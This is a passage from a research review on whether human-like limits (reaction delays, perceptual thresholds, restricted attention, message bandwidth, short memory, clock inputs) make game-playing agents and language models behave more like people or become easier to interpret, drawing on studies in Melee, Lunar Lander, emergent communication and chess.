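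If a delay makes a very strong agent weaker, the agent may become more humanlike only because its strength is closer to a person's. The chess results are a reason not to expect this in every game, but any experiment on speed limits still needs to compare the delayed agent with an equally strong one that has no delay.

The agents' two-speed networks may have mattered more than their reaction time. Each network had a fast part that responded at every step and a slow part that updated less often. Training penalized the fast part for departing from the slow part's predictions, which served as a kind of default policy. Only agents with this design waited in the opponents' base. Removing the slow part presumably removes the penalty too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the slow part from that of the penalty.

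The agents could be predictable on a familiar map, despite their speed. Two professional games testers played as a team against a pair of agents on a single complicated map. They mapped the agents' preferred routes and planned flag captures that avoided them. After six hours of practice, the testers won consistently. On maps that changed every game, they found no such plan and won only 25% of the time.

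### Predicting the present to overcome a delay

A delay matters more in *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a fighting game in which an attack can begin and land within a fraction of a second. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) wanted an agent that could play it with human reaction times. They hoped that human limits might also lead to "more interesting and relatable strategies", but they measured only performance.

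Each action went into a queue and took effect a fixed number of steps after the agent chose it. Longer delays lowered scores in five of the six Atari games tested and led to much worse results in *Melee*. By the time an action takes effect, the agent's character may be mid-jump or stunned by a blow, so an action that was sensible when chosen may be useless.

Firoiu and colleagues addressed this with a second network that predicts the near future. It starts from the latest observation and predicts the game's state after each queued action in turn. The policy then chooses an action for the predicted state instead of the observed one. The researchers compare this with human vision, since people tend to see a moving object slightly ahead of where it was when the light reached their eyes.

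An agent with a 200-millisecond delay and no predictions lost all six games against an opponent ranked 41st in the world. An agent with predictions won three games and lost five, after less training. Another agent, with a 233-millisecond delay, won two and lost five. Predictions also helped when the agents played one another, but not when they played the game's built-in computer player, which is easy to exploit.

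A delay therefore gives an agent a reason to anticipate, as people do, but not necessarily to adopt a human plan. If its predictions were perfect, it could play exactly as it would have without the delay. It has to change its strategy only where it can't predict what will happen, for example because an opponent may do several things. Firoiu and colleagues also built the prediction network into the agent themselves, and the agents without it mostly just played worse.

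They point out that a delay doesn't limit how many actions an agent takes. An agent that acts every two frames makes 1,800 actions per minute, while top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400. They suggest that an agent able to choose not to act might learn more effectively, because it is easier to work out which actions led to reward when there are fewer of them. This is another possible reason AlphaStar did worse without a cap.

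### Copying several human limits at once

Some researchers combine limits to imitate a human body more fully. Fujii, Sato and colleagues (2013) studied such agents in *Evaluating Human-like Behaviors of Video-Game Agents Autonomously Acquired with Biological Constraints*. In related work on the running and jumping game *Infinite Mario Bros.*, Fujii and colleagues gave their agents fluctuation, delay and fatigue, and a drive to balance practicing familiar things against trying new ones.

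These limits could affect strategy as well as timing. An agent that can't tell exactly where an enemy is has a reason to jump early or wait for it to pass, and one that gets tired has a reason to avoid pointless jumps. Fujii and colleagues acknowledged that their earlier work hadn't adequately tested whether people saw such agents as humanlike, so they asked people to judge. Asking people is a sensible way to test a game character, but a less sensible way to test its strategy.

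*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison between speed-limited agents and people. It uses *Lunar Lander*, a simulation in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad with a main engine and two side thrusters. The agents learned without human recordings, so any resemblance to people can't come from imitating recorded play.

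The limits come from research on human reactions and perception. Each agent has its own average for each kind of delay, and the exact delay varies from one action to the next.

| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Time to process what is on the screen | 80–110 ms on average |
| Time to carry out a key press | 60–80 ms on average |
| Recovery time after an action | 120–150 ms on average |
| Shortest possible key press | 80 ms |
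| Smallest noticeable change in speed | 7–11%, with a fixed minimum |
| Smallest noticeable change in tilt | about 2.6–4.6°, less when nearly upright |

An agent with these perceptual limits keeps acting on the last value it noticed until the true value differs from it by enough. If its threshold is 10% and it last noticed the craft falling at a speed of 1.00, it won't notice 1.05 but will notice 1.10, even if the speed changed gradually. Simmons and colleagues let the agent know immediately which side key it is pressing, since a person can feel this without looking at the screen.

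Twenty people who were new to the game flew ten landings each. The researchers then ran 45 limited agents and 45 unlimited agents from the same starting positions, and described each player's flying with 22 features, such as how long they held each key and how fast they were moving at the end. They compared groups with a measure called energy distance:

distance = 2 × (average gap between groups) − (average gap within one group) − (average gap within the other)

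Subtracting the gaps within each group keeps a varied group from seeming far away just because its members differ from one another. The distance from people was 4.12 for the limited agents and 7.41 for the unlimited ones. When the researchers split the people into two random halves, the average distance between the halves was 1.19, with 95% of splits between 0.57 and 3.03. The limits clearly brought the agents closer to people, but the agents were still farther from people than the two halves usually were from each other.

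### Which resemblances come directly from the limits

The limited agents were closer to people on 15 of the 22 features. The limits act directly on key presses, so a resemblance there is less informative than a resemblance in how the craft flies.

| Feature | People | Limited agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
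| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Time to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Time with no engine on | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Speed of descent | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Length of a flight | 5.2 s | 8.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Tilt at the end | 21° | 8° | 0.5° |
| Score | 77 | 109 | 286 |

The close match in side-thruster presses may come partly from the limits themselves. The 80-millisecond minimum doesn't require an average of 280 milliseconds, but the recovery time also stops an agent from tapping the keys quickly, and even an agent that pressed keys at random would make longer presses under these limits. Simmons and colleagues could check how much of the match comes from learning by imposing the same limits on a random agent, or on one that had already trained without them.

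Both kinds of agent also lost reward for using fuel, 0.3 for each 20-millisecond frame of main-engine thrust and 0.021 for each frame of side thrust. The penalty didn't stop the unlimited agents from tapping the side keys six times a second, because ten short taps incur the same penalty as one long press of the same total length. A designer who wants fewer presses would have to penalize each press instead of the time the engine is on.

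The limited agents also ended their flights more like people did, although the limits don't specify how a flight should end. Their average final speed, tilt and distance from the pad were closer to people's. The distribution of their final speeds overlapped with people's by 77%, compared with 50% for the unlimited agents. The limits made little difference to the overlap for final tilt, which was 78% for the limited agents and 75% for the unlimited ones, though Simmons and colleagues emphasize the 78% figure, the highest for any feature.

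Even these results may only reflect a difference in skill. People often crashed, so on average they ended their flights fast and tilted, while the unlimited agents landed almost perfectly. Anything that made the agents worse at landing would probably have brought their endings closer to people's. An unlimited agent stopped partway through training, at a score of around 100, would be a useful comparison. If it ended its flights the same way as the limited agents, the resemblance would come from lower skill rather than from human limits in particular.

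The limits seem to have changed how the agents flew, but partly by making them less like people. On average, the limited agents descended about a third more slowly than people, took one and a half times as long to finish, and kept an engine running more of the time. A slow descent makes sense when information is late and imprecise, because it leaves more time to fix mistakes. The people had similar limits but came down faster and crashed more.

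To correct a tilt, the limited agents fired a thruster 131 milliseconds after the craft passed a set angle. Their processing and key-press delays total 140 to 190 milliseconds on average, so they must often have started the correction before the craft reached that angle. They could do this because they still had an exact reading of how fast the craft was turning and could use it to predict the tilt. As in *Melee*, an agent with a delay benefits from anticipating, and these agents apparently anticipated better than the people did.

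The people had much less practice than the agents, which could explain a lot of this. Each person's ten flights lasted under a minute in total, while an agent could train for up to 2.5 million steps, or about 14 hours of game time. Resource rationality predicts what people do once they have had a chance to adapt to a task, and these people had barely started. After several hours they might descend slowly too. Recording people again after long practice would show whether the agents are more like experts than beginners.

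The limited agents also varied less from one another than people did. The standard deviation of their average main-engine press was 49 milliseconds, compared with 171 for people, and the standard deviation of their scores was 50, compared with 211. Giving each agent slightly different reaction times and eyesight evidently doesn't reproduce the ways people differ, such as how cautious they are or how quickly they learn.

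### Training with limited partners

Simmons and colleagues built these agents as practice partners, to prepare another agent to work with people. They gave one player the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither could land alone. Agents that train together often develop habits that only they share, and then do badly with new partners. Partners with human limits might prevent this by making the learner cope with late and clumsy help.

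They trained agents with four kinds of partner, then tested each agent with new partners of the same kind and of the other three kinds.

| Partners used in training | Score with new partners of the same kind | Score with the other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with human limits | 203 | 267 |
| A population of unlimited agents | 278 | 243 |
| Unlimited agents saved at three stages of training | 280 | 233 |
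| One agent that learned jointly | 243 | 223 |

Only the agent that trained with limited partners scored higher with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with the kind it trained with. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because every agent scored lowest with limited partners, so an agent trained with them was almost certain to improve with easier ones. In a fairer comparison, which scored two agents at a time with the same partners, unfamiliar to both, it was 27.5 points ahead of the agent that learned jointly but did not clearly differ from the other two.

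The limited partners did vary much more than the other kinds in how hard they were to work with. The standard deviation of scores across them was above 100 for every agent tested, compared with 7 to 29 for the other kinds. This variety could help prepare agents to work with people, who also vary widely in skill.

Simmons and colleagues plan to test this with 100 people, who will each fly 20 landings with each of the four kinds of agent. If the agents that trained with limited partners do best, those partners must resemble people in some way that matters for teamwork. To show that the resemblance comes from human limits, not just from practice with unreliable partners, the researchers would also need a group of unlimited partners that are as varied and as hard to work with.

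## Do limits on what an agent sees or says make it easier to understand?

If a driving agent steers by only ten small pieces of the camera image, a person can look at those pieces and see what it is reacting to. Two agents that can exchange only a few symbols might have to give each symbol a clear meaning. Both kinds of limit have made agents easier to understand in some experiments. In others, the agents recovered the missing information another way, or developed codes that nobody else could read.

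### Ten patches of a road

People often miss things in plain sight while they concentrate on something else. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built an agent with a similar restriction. It divides each image into 529 overlapping patches, each seven pixels square. Every patch has one vote, which it splits among all the patches according to a learned comparison of their pixels. A small network then chooses the action using only the positions of the ten patches with the most votes.

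In a car-racing game, the agent averaged 914 points, above the 900 that counts as solving it. Tang and colleagues highlighted the chosen patches on the screen. Most were on the edges of the road, and they moved to a turn shortly before the car changed direction. The left edge got more attention than the right, which makes sense because the car always drives counterclockwise around a loop.

In a second game, where the agent dodges fireballs, it chose patches on the fireballs and on a portrait at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller used the portrait as a fixed point for judging distances. The highlighting can't confirm this because it shows only where the agent looks, not how it uses what it sees.

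The agent also coped well with some changes to the racing game that weren't part of its training. The table compares it with PPO, a standard learning method, and with an agent that first learns to compress whole images.

| Change | Ten patches | PPO | Compressed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 914 | 865 | 901 |
| New shades for road and grass | 866 | 505 | 655 |
| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 615 | 166 |
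| Red blob near the car | 898 | 855 | 446 |

The agent failed under other changes. When Tang and colleagues drew a fake lane beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on the fake lane. When they replaced the grass with a video, it stopped, and the patches it was attending to were on a cat in the video. They acknowledge that the changes in the table suited their method, because none altered what the agent needed to look at.

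The most troubling case for interpretability was an agent that Tang and colleagues trained from scratch with random noise in place of the grass. All its patches fell on the noise, yet it averaged 577 points. It was probably finding the road from the gaps in the noise, since they call its strategy "noise-avoiding" and it scored higher with 20 patches than with ten. Someone looking at the highlighted patches might instead conclude that the agent was ignoring the road.

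A follow-up, *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025), replaces the square patches with proto-objects, image regions that seem to belong together. A person can probably name such a region more easily than a seven-pixel square, which should make the selection easier to describe. But this wouldn't by itself prevent an agent from finding the road by looking everywhere else.

### Predicting the frames an agent can't see

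In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) hid whole observations instead of parts of them. At each step, the agent's policy received the real observation with a fixed probability. Otherwise it received a prediction that a second network, the world model, made from the previous observation and action. The policy got no signal of which kind it had received. Freeman and colleagues trained both networks only to earn reward, with no penalty for wrong predictions, so the world model learned to predict only as far as this helped the policy.

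One task was to swing up a pole hinged to a cart and balance it. Agents that saw one in every ten observations on average still succeeded most of the time. With one in 20, they succeeded about half the time. In the racing game, agents could still drive around the track when they saw only 30% of the frames.

To find out what the world models had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new agents entirely inside them and then tested these agents on the real task. In one world model, the pole came to rest at a slant. An agent trained there could swing up the real pole but balanced it only briefly. Freeman and colleagues explain that swinging the pole up is hard, so the original policy needed good predictions to do it. Balancing the pole is easy with an occasional real observation, so the world model's predictions of that part didn't have to be accurate.

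The other world models had similar gaps. In the racing game, one predicted small movements of the car and some upcoming turns, but also a turn that didn't exist. In a grid where agents collected apples and avoided fires, predicting correctly was mostly simple, because everything in view shifts left when the agent moves right. A typical world model learned this for moves down and to the right, but not for moves up or to the left.

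Even under the same limit on observation, how readable the predictions were also depended on the type of network. The world model just described, which was convolutional, learned partly readable predictions. Fully connected world models, which don't treat every part of the grid alike, learned predictions that Freeman and colleagues call "completely uninterpretable", but their agents did almost as well.

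The more accurate world model also wasn't always the more useful one. On the pole task, some of these world models were better for training new agents than a network of the same size that had learned to predict observations directly. This advantage disappeared when the direct predictor was ten times as wide. When agents saw most observations, they didn't need a world model and it learned very little. Anyone who wants to read an agent's expectations from its world model would have to check the model's predictions against reality, especially in situations that matter little for reward.

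### When hidden information leaks

A limit on observation may have little effect if the agent can work out what it can't see. Suppose a designer hides the angle of a pole but lets the agent observe how fast the pole is turning. The agent can add up the changes:

angle now = starting angle + sum of (turning rate × length of each step)

If the pole starts upright and turns at 10, 20 and then 30 degrees per second for a tenth of a second each, it leans 1 + 2 + 3, or 6 degrees. An agent with memory can learn to add up these changes, but small errors build up. If its speed reading is always half a degree per second too high, its estimate of the angle will be wrong by 30 degrees after a minute.

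Even an agent that doesn't know the pole's starting angle can estimate the current one, because a pole speeds up more the further it leans. If the pole is light, one meter long and has a weight at the top, its turning rate increases each second by about ten times its angle. So if the turning rate rises by 2 degrees per second within a tenth of a second, the pole is leaning about 2 degrees, once the agent allows for its own pushes on the cart. The limited agents in *Lunar Lander* could use their exact turning rate in a similar way.

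The controller in Tang and colleagues' agent never receives the contents of a patch, but the vote favors patches that contain a fireball or a turn marker, so a patch's position already indicates a lot about its content. An ordered list of ten patches out of 529 can carry up to about 90 bits per image, whereas Eysenbach and colleagues capped some of their agents at 0.3 bits per observation. For a controller with only 16 memory units, ten patches may hardly be a limit.

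Freeman and colleagues point out another possible leak. A world model could fill its substitute observations with information that only the policy can use. The two together would then be an agent with a private memory. They tried to prevent this by keeping most of their policies small.

A cap on total information is harder to get around, because it counts bits from any source. But it can't stop the agent from learning one particular fact, such as the pole's angle. A designer who wants to hide that fact could test the limit by training a separate network to estimate the fact from everything the agent still receives, including past observations. If the estimates are accurate, the agent still receives most of the information the designer wanted to hide.

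### Private codes between agents

Around 2017, several research groups reported that agents had invented humanlike languages while learning to cooperate. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) showed that whether the languages were humanlike depended heavily on how researchers restricted the agents' conversation.

Kottur and colleagues' game has 64 objects, combining four colors, four shapes and four styles. One agent, the asker, has to report two attributes of an object it can't see, such as its color and shape. The other, the answerer, sees the object but doesn't know which attributes the asker needs. Each agent sends one symbol per round for two rounds. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects, under three different sets of limits, then tested them on the rest.

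| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer has memory | Both attributes right for new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

All the pairs were perfect on the objects they had trained on. When the answerer had 64 symbols to choose from, it mostly ignored the questions and used two symbols as a code for the whole object. For example, symbol 14 followed by symbol 31 meant a filled red triangle. Such a code doesn't help with an object the agents have never named.

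The agents used the same answer symbol to mean different things in the first and second rounds, so a reader would have to know the round to interpret a symbol. They did this even though twelve symbols were exactly enough to give each color, shape and style its own name.

In the third version, Kottur and colleagues erased the answerer's memory after each round, so it couldn't tell the rounds apart. The agents then developed a compositional code, in which each part of a message has its own meaning. The questioner sent X to ask for the color, Y for the shape and Z for the style. The answer 1 meant blue after a question about color and triangle after one about shape. A person who knows these meanings can predict much of a conversation about a new object.

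The third version removed the memory and also had fewer answer symbols, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two changes. Removing the memory was probably more important, because four symbols over two rounds still allow 16 combinations, enough to give every pair of values its own code.

Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, studied the number of bits in a message and the size of the networks. A speaker described six attributes with ten possible values each, for a million combinations, and a listener had to reconstruct them. A fully compositional code gives each attribute its own four bits, because three bits can distinguish only eight values. Grouping attributes saves bits but requires a larger codebook:

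| How the code treats the attributes | Bits per message | Codebook entries |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 24 | 60 |
| In pairs | 21 | 300 |
| In threes | 20 | 2,000 |
| All six together | 20 | 1,000,000 |

A cap below 24 bits rules out a perfectly compositional code, which is the easiest kind to read. Resnick and colleagues found that even fairly small networks could learn such a code with 24 bits. Larger networks could also manage with fewer bits, but only with codes that weren't fully compositional. No network succeeded with 20 bits, although this is enough in theory.

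Resnick and colleagues also expected very large networks to memorize combinations instead of learning a compositional code. One network did, getting every training example right and every validation example wrong. But among networks with up to about 1.5 million parameters, they found no size above which compositional codes disappeared. Limiting a network's size may encourage readable messages, but their results don't show that the limit is necessary.

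A compositional code may also benefit the agents less than Kottur and colleagues' results suggest. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) reports no correlation between how compositional a language was and how well agents could use it for new combinations. But new agents learned compositional languages more easily, even when they had a different type of network. A designer who wants a code people can learn might therefore do better to keep introducing new partners than to keep reducing the number of bits.

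### Message length: a cap and a penalty

In human languages, common words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents would develop the same pattern. A speaker had to identify one of 1,000 items to a listener, using a message of up to 30 symbols. The most common item came up 1,000 times as often as the rarest.

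The agents gave the most common items the longest messages, which is the opposite of what people do. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, messages averaged 29.4 symbols, weighted by how often each item came up. The best possible code would have averaged 2.3, and the 1,000 most common English words average 3.7 on the same measure. Longer messages were easier for the listener to tell apart, and the speaker had no reason to save effort.

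Chaabouni and colleagues then penalized the speaker for each symbol. Common items now got shorter messages, and the average length fell to 7.2. With a larger penalty, fewer training runs succeeded, and beyond a certain point the agents couldn't learn to communicate at all. The 2024 review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* treats the initial lack of shorter messages for common items, and their appearance under the penalty, as a leading example of how machine languages can differ from human ones.

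Shorter messages aren't necessarily easier to understand. Chaabouni and colleagues made the lengths of their agents' messages more humanlike by penalizing longer ones, but a person would still need a dictionary to read them. They note that random typing can also produce a language in which common words are short.

### Shorter memory and human reading times

Language models learn from human text, so people can read what they write. But a model can keep exact access to thousands of earlier words, while a reader quickly forgets the wording of a sentence. If a model's memory were more like a reader's, its expectations about upcoming words might be too.

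Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives it as the next word. A word with probability one half has a surprisal of one bit, and a word with probability one eighth has a surprisal of three bits. People generally spend longer reading words with high surprisal, so researchers can compare models by how much their surprisal values improve predictions of reading times.

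In *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022), Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues gave models either the whole sentence so far or only its last few words. The table shows how much surprisal improved the forecasts. Its units are comparable only within a language. GPT-2 is a family of OpenAI models from 2019.

| Model | Whole sentence so far | Previous word only |
|---|---|---|
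| GPT-2, largest | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| GPT-2, smallest | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Small English model trained on Wikipedia | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Small Japanese model | 10.7 | 12.8 |

The largest GPT-2 was the least humanlike when it saw the whole sentence, and it gained the most from the limit. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that eye movements may reflect only the shallow part of reading, and that making the models less confident might have a similar effect to the limit. They don't conclude that readers remember only one word.

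Later studies disagree about how general the benefit is. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, made models favor recent words without cutting off earlier ones. Adding this bias to an already trained model worsened its overall fit to six collections of reading times. Their model was very small, and they had chosen its design because it already fitted reading times well, so it may have had little to gain.

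Training with the bias from the start clearly improved results for one of the two versions tested, ALiBi, which reduces the weight of earlier words at different rates in different parts of the model. All else equal, a word eight places back gets about 14% of the current word's weight where the weight falls fastest, and about 97% where it falls slowest. Training with the other version, which uses a single rate, gave slightly worse results. So a limit can work better when the model learns under it, but this depends on the form of the limit.

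Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, tried to match human forgetting more closely. They took the shape of the memory loss from psychological research and trained small models on ten million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. Forgetting that began with the most recent word made the models worse at predicting text. When the models remembered the last three to seven words perfectly and forgot only earlier ones, they predicted text better than models with perfect memory and did better on grammar tests.

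This supports an old idea in psychology that a limited memory helps children learn language, perhaps because they have to notice structure instead of memorizing words. But the same models were worse at predicting human reading times. Thamma and Heilbron found that the usual explanation, that models memorize rare words too well, couldn't account for this. They also point out that ALiBi mostly works over much longer stretches of text than human working memory does, so its success is weak evidence that humanlike forgetting makes a model more humanlike.

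The relevant human limit may be how many interpretations of a sentence people keep in mind, rather than how many words they remember. Shortening a language model's context doesn't impose that limit. In "While the boy washed the dog barked", most readers first take the dog to be what the boy washed, and have to start again at "barked". *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing* (2026) reports that language models consistently underestimate how much such sentences slow people down. It considers a reader who keeps only a few possible interpretations in mind and so may have dropped the right one.

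Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, raises a more basic objection, similar to the one critics make to resource rationality. For almost any pattern of reading difficulty, some possible language model has surprisal that fits it perfectly. Cotterell also proposes a similar remedy, basing the model on independent knowledge of readers, such as the limits of their memory. Thamma and Heilbron came close to this, and their model's fit got worse. This is only one result from small models, but it is evidence against expecting a more humanlike memory limit to automatically make behavior more humanlike.

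## Is it the limit or the human data that makes behavior humanlike?

AlphaStar's training penalized it for departing from a policy that imitated people, so a larger penalty would have pushed it toward human play. In Breakout, the agent was penalized for taking control instead of moving randomly, and a larger penalty would have made its play more random. A limit's effect may therefore depend mostly on the agent's default policy, which is the one it follows when the limit keeps it from doing better.

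### A formula for falling back

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, make this idea exact. Let π₀(a|s) be the probability that the default policy takes action a in situation s, and let Q(s,a) be the reward the agent can expect from that action. The agent chooses its own policy π to maximize

Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − (1/β) Σ π(a|s) log[π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

Both sums run over the available actions. The left-hand sum is the expected reward, and the right-hand sum is the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the default. A small β penalizes departures from the default heavily, so it represents a tight limit.

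To find the best policy, multiply each action's default probability by exp(βQ(s,a)), add up the results to get a total Z, and divide by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. Call this policy π*. Because Q(s,a) equals (1/β) log exp(βQ(s,a)), the two sums above combine into

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL[π ‖ π*]

Z is the same whichever policy the agent chooses, so the agent can only do better by reducing the KL divergence. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical. The best policy is therefore π* itself:

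π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) × exp(βQ(s,a))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent follows its default as β falls to zero and settles on the best action as β grows, whatever the default was.

Suppose a chess position offers two moves, a familiar one and another worth 1 point more. People play the familiar move 80% of the time. The table shows how often an agent plays the familiar move with a human default and with a uniform default, which gives both moves equal probability.

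| Default policy | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Tightening the limit brings both agents closer to people in this position, but the agent with the uniform default gets no closer than choosing between the two moves with equal probability. Tightening the limit also makes that agent harder to predict. An observer who always guesses its likelier move is right 95% of the time at β = 3, 73% at β = 1 and 50% at β = 0. For the agent with the human default, the same observer's accuracy falls from 83% to 60%, then rises to 80%.

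In another position, people might find the better move 80% of the time. The agent with the uniform default finds it 95% of the time at β = 3, 73% at β = 1 and 50% at β = 0. Here a moderate limit makes the agent resemble people, but a tight one makes it play worse than they do. No single β can fit both positions, because people find some good moves easily and miss others that are worth just as much. Only the human default contains information about which moves people find. This may be why weakened chess engines don't make human mistakes.

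Ortega and colleagues also describe a search procedure that produces exactly these probabilities. The agent draws a candidate action from its default and accepts it with probability exp(β × (its value − the best possible value)). If it rejects the candidate, it draws again. At β = 3, an agent in the first position always accepts the better move but accepts the familiar one only 5% of the time. With the human default, it examines 4.2 candidates on average, compared with about two at β = 1, where it is less selective. An agent with time for only one candidate has to accept whatever its default suggests.

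The formula fits some limits better than others. Ortega and colleagues assume that a single number, β, can represent every constraint on the agent's thinking. A minimum length for key presses doesn't fit that assumption, because it removes some actions altogether. The default can also be the agent's own average behavior, as in Wu and Sims's model of reaction time, and this needn't resemble a person's.

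Researchers need to measure the default independently, as with the limits in resource-rational models, because otherwise they could choose a default to fit any behavior. They can measure it in chess because websites have recorded billions of human moves.

### Search anchored to human play

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022), Jacob, Wu and colleagues trained policies to imitate human players of chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy, then searched for better moves while penalizing departures from those policies. In chess and Go, the search made the policies stronger and better at predicting human moves. In Diplomacy, where players form and break alliances, the policy with search predicted human moves about as well as imitation alone but played much better.

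These results seem to conflict with the finding that search made Maia worse at predicting people. The difference is probably how closely the search keeps to human play. People look ahead, so a little search can find moves they would find, but a search that strays too far from human play to look for winning moves finds ones they would miss.

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) developed this approach in a chess program called Allie. Allie learned from 91 million human games to predict a player's next move, how long the player would think, and who would win. Without search, it matched 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia models on the same test.

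GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, matched 53.7% of human moves. Zhang and colleagues warn that a fair comparison with Allie is difficult because GPT-3.5's training data may have included far more chess. Still, GPT-3.5 predicted human moves better than Maia did, although nobody designed it to play chess or gave it a chess player's limits. This suggests that the resemblance to human play comes from human records.

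When Allie searches, it examines more continuations in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. If it examined ten per predicted second, it would examine ten for a routine recapture predicted to take one second and 200 for a difficult decision predicted to take 20. Zhang and colleagues set the rate so that Allie averaged 50 continuations per move.

They tested several versions in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people, aiming to match each opponent's strength. The version with adaptive search came within 49 Elo points on average, a gap at which the stronger player would expect to score about 57%. It did substantially better than versions that didn't search or that always searched exactly 50 continuations, so the way the program distributed its computation mattered even when the average amount was the same. The adaptive version also played about as well as opponents rated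 2500, near grandmaster level, while the version without search was weaker than they were. Strong players look ahead, so more computation can sometimes make a program that imitates them more humanlike.

Maia-3 later raised the published accuracy to 57.1%, although it was tested on different positions from Allie. None of these models is limited in the way a chess player is. Their gains have come from records of human games, larger or better-designed networks and, in Allie's case, some extra search.

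### Showing a model the clock

Chess players have a fixed amount of time for a whole game, and they make more mistakes as it runs out. Maia and its successors did not take the clock as an input, and their training data excluded positions from the point where a player first dropped below 30 seconds. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) kept those positions and trained two otherwise nearly identical models on 1.8 billion positions. One received the time control, both players' remaining time and the time they had spent on the last eight moves, while the other received zeros in place of these values.

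Dziwniel and Lu tested both models on about 1.5 million positions from games played in May 2026, after the training data ended.

| Share of starting time left | Accuracy without clock | Accuracy with clock | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 54.18% | 54.76% | 0.58 |
| 20–50% | 58.60% | 59.41% | 0.81 |
| 5–20% | 58.45% | 59.60% | 1.15 |
| Under 5% | 56.61% | 59.05% | 2.45 |
| All positions | 55.46% | 56.19% | 0.73 |

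The overall gain is small, but it more than triples in severe time trouble. Dziwniel and Lu repeated the comparison with three shorter training runs for each model and found the same pattern.

In severe time trouble, the gain was 1.93 points for players rated 1200 to 1500 and 2.66 for those rated 2100 to 2500. Dziwniel and Lu suggest that stronger players respond to the clock more systematically because they have practiced managing their time. Resource rationality would also predict this, since practice gives people time to adapt.

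People were also easier to predict with little time left than with plenty, at least for the model that took the clock as input. Its accuracy was 59.05% when players had under 5% of their time left and 54.76% when they had over half. Time pressure may not be the cause, because players usually run short of time late in a game, when there are fewer pieces and often fewer sensible moves.

Dziwniel and Lu measured mistakes by comparing moves with those Stockfish preferred. People's average loss per move rose from 0.60 of a pawn with plenty of time to 1.36 in severe time trouble. The model without clock information played slightly too badly when people had plenty of time and too well when they didn't, as expected of a model that has to average over both. In severe time trouble, its moves lost 0.15 of a pawn less than people's, while the loss for the model with clock information was within about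 0.01 of a pawn of theirs.

The clearest evidence comes from 183,426 positions in which the human player was short of time. Dziwniel and Lu gave the models the same boards and changed only the time information. The table covers positions where players had under 5% of their time left, and the pattern was the same at 5–20%.

| Player | Share of moves that were blunders |
|---|---|
| People | 11.6% |
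| Model with the true clock | 11.4% |
| Model without a clock | 9.5% |
| Model with a false clock showing plenty of time | 9.0% |

The model does the same computation for every move, whatever the clock shows, yet a false clock reading was enough to make it blunder less. It had learned from human games how people play under a time limit, but had no such limit itself. Capping Stockfish's search did limit its computation, but didn't produce humanlike mistakes.

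This method can reproduce the effects of a limit only if there are records of people playing under it. Such records might not exist for games with one second per move, or with half the board hidden. An agent that actually has the limit could still adapt to it, and if resource rationality is right, its adaptation would be a reasonable guess at how people would respond. Limits may be most useful for predicting behavior in new conditions, but none of the chess models tests this.

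A larger version of the clock model also predicted human moves better than Maia-3. On new games filtered the way Maia-3's developers prefer, it matched 57.88% of moves to Maia-3's 57.46%. On all positions, including the fastest games and time scrambles, it matched 56.79% to Maia-3's 55.45%. In severe time trouble, it led by 4.9 percentage points, but 4.3 of those disappeared when Dziwniel and Lu replaced the clock information with that of random positions. The two models also differ in training data and method, but this drop shows that the larger model was using the clock.

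Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, found that the clock helped a smaller model more. Otter matched 47.61% of moves from the board and the players' ratings alone, 52.85% when it also received the last 20 moves, and 55.23% with the clock and time control as well. The clock information added 2.38 points, about three times as much as in Dziwniel and Lu's comparison. This is surprising because Otter covers only slower games, in which players are less often short of time. Otter may have improved more because it was a weaker model. Dziwniel and Lu's model without the clock was already more accurate than the full version of Otter, though on different positions.

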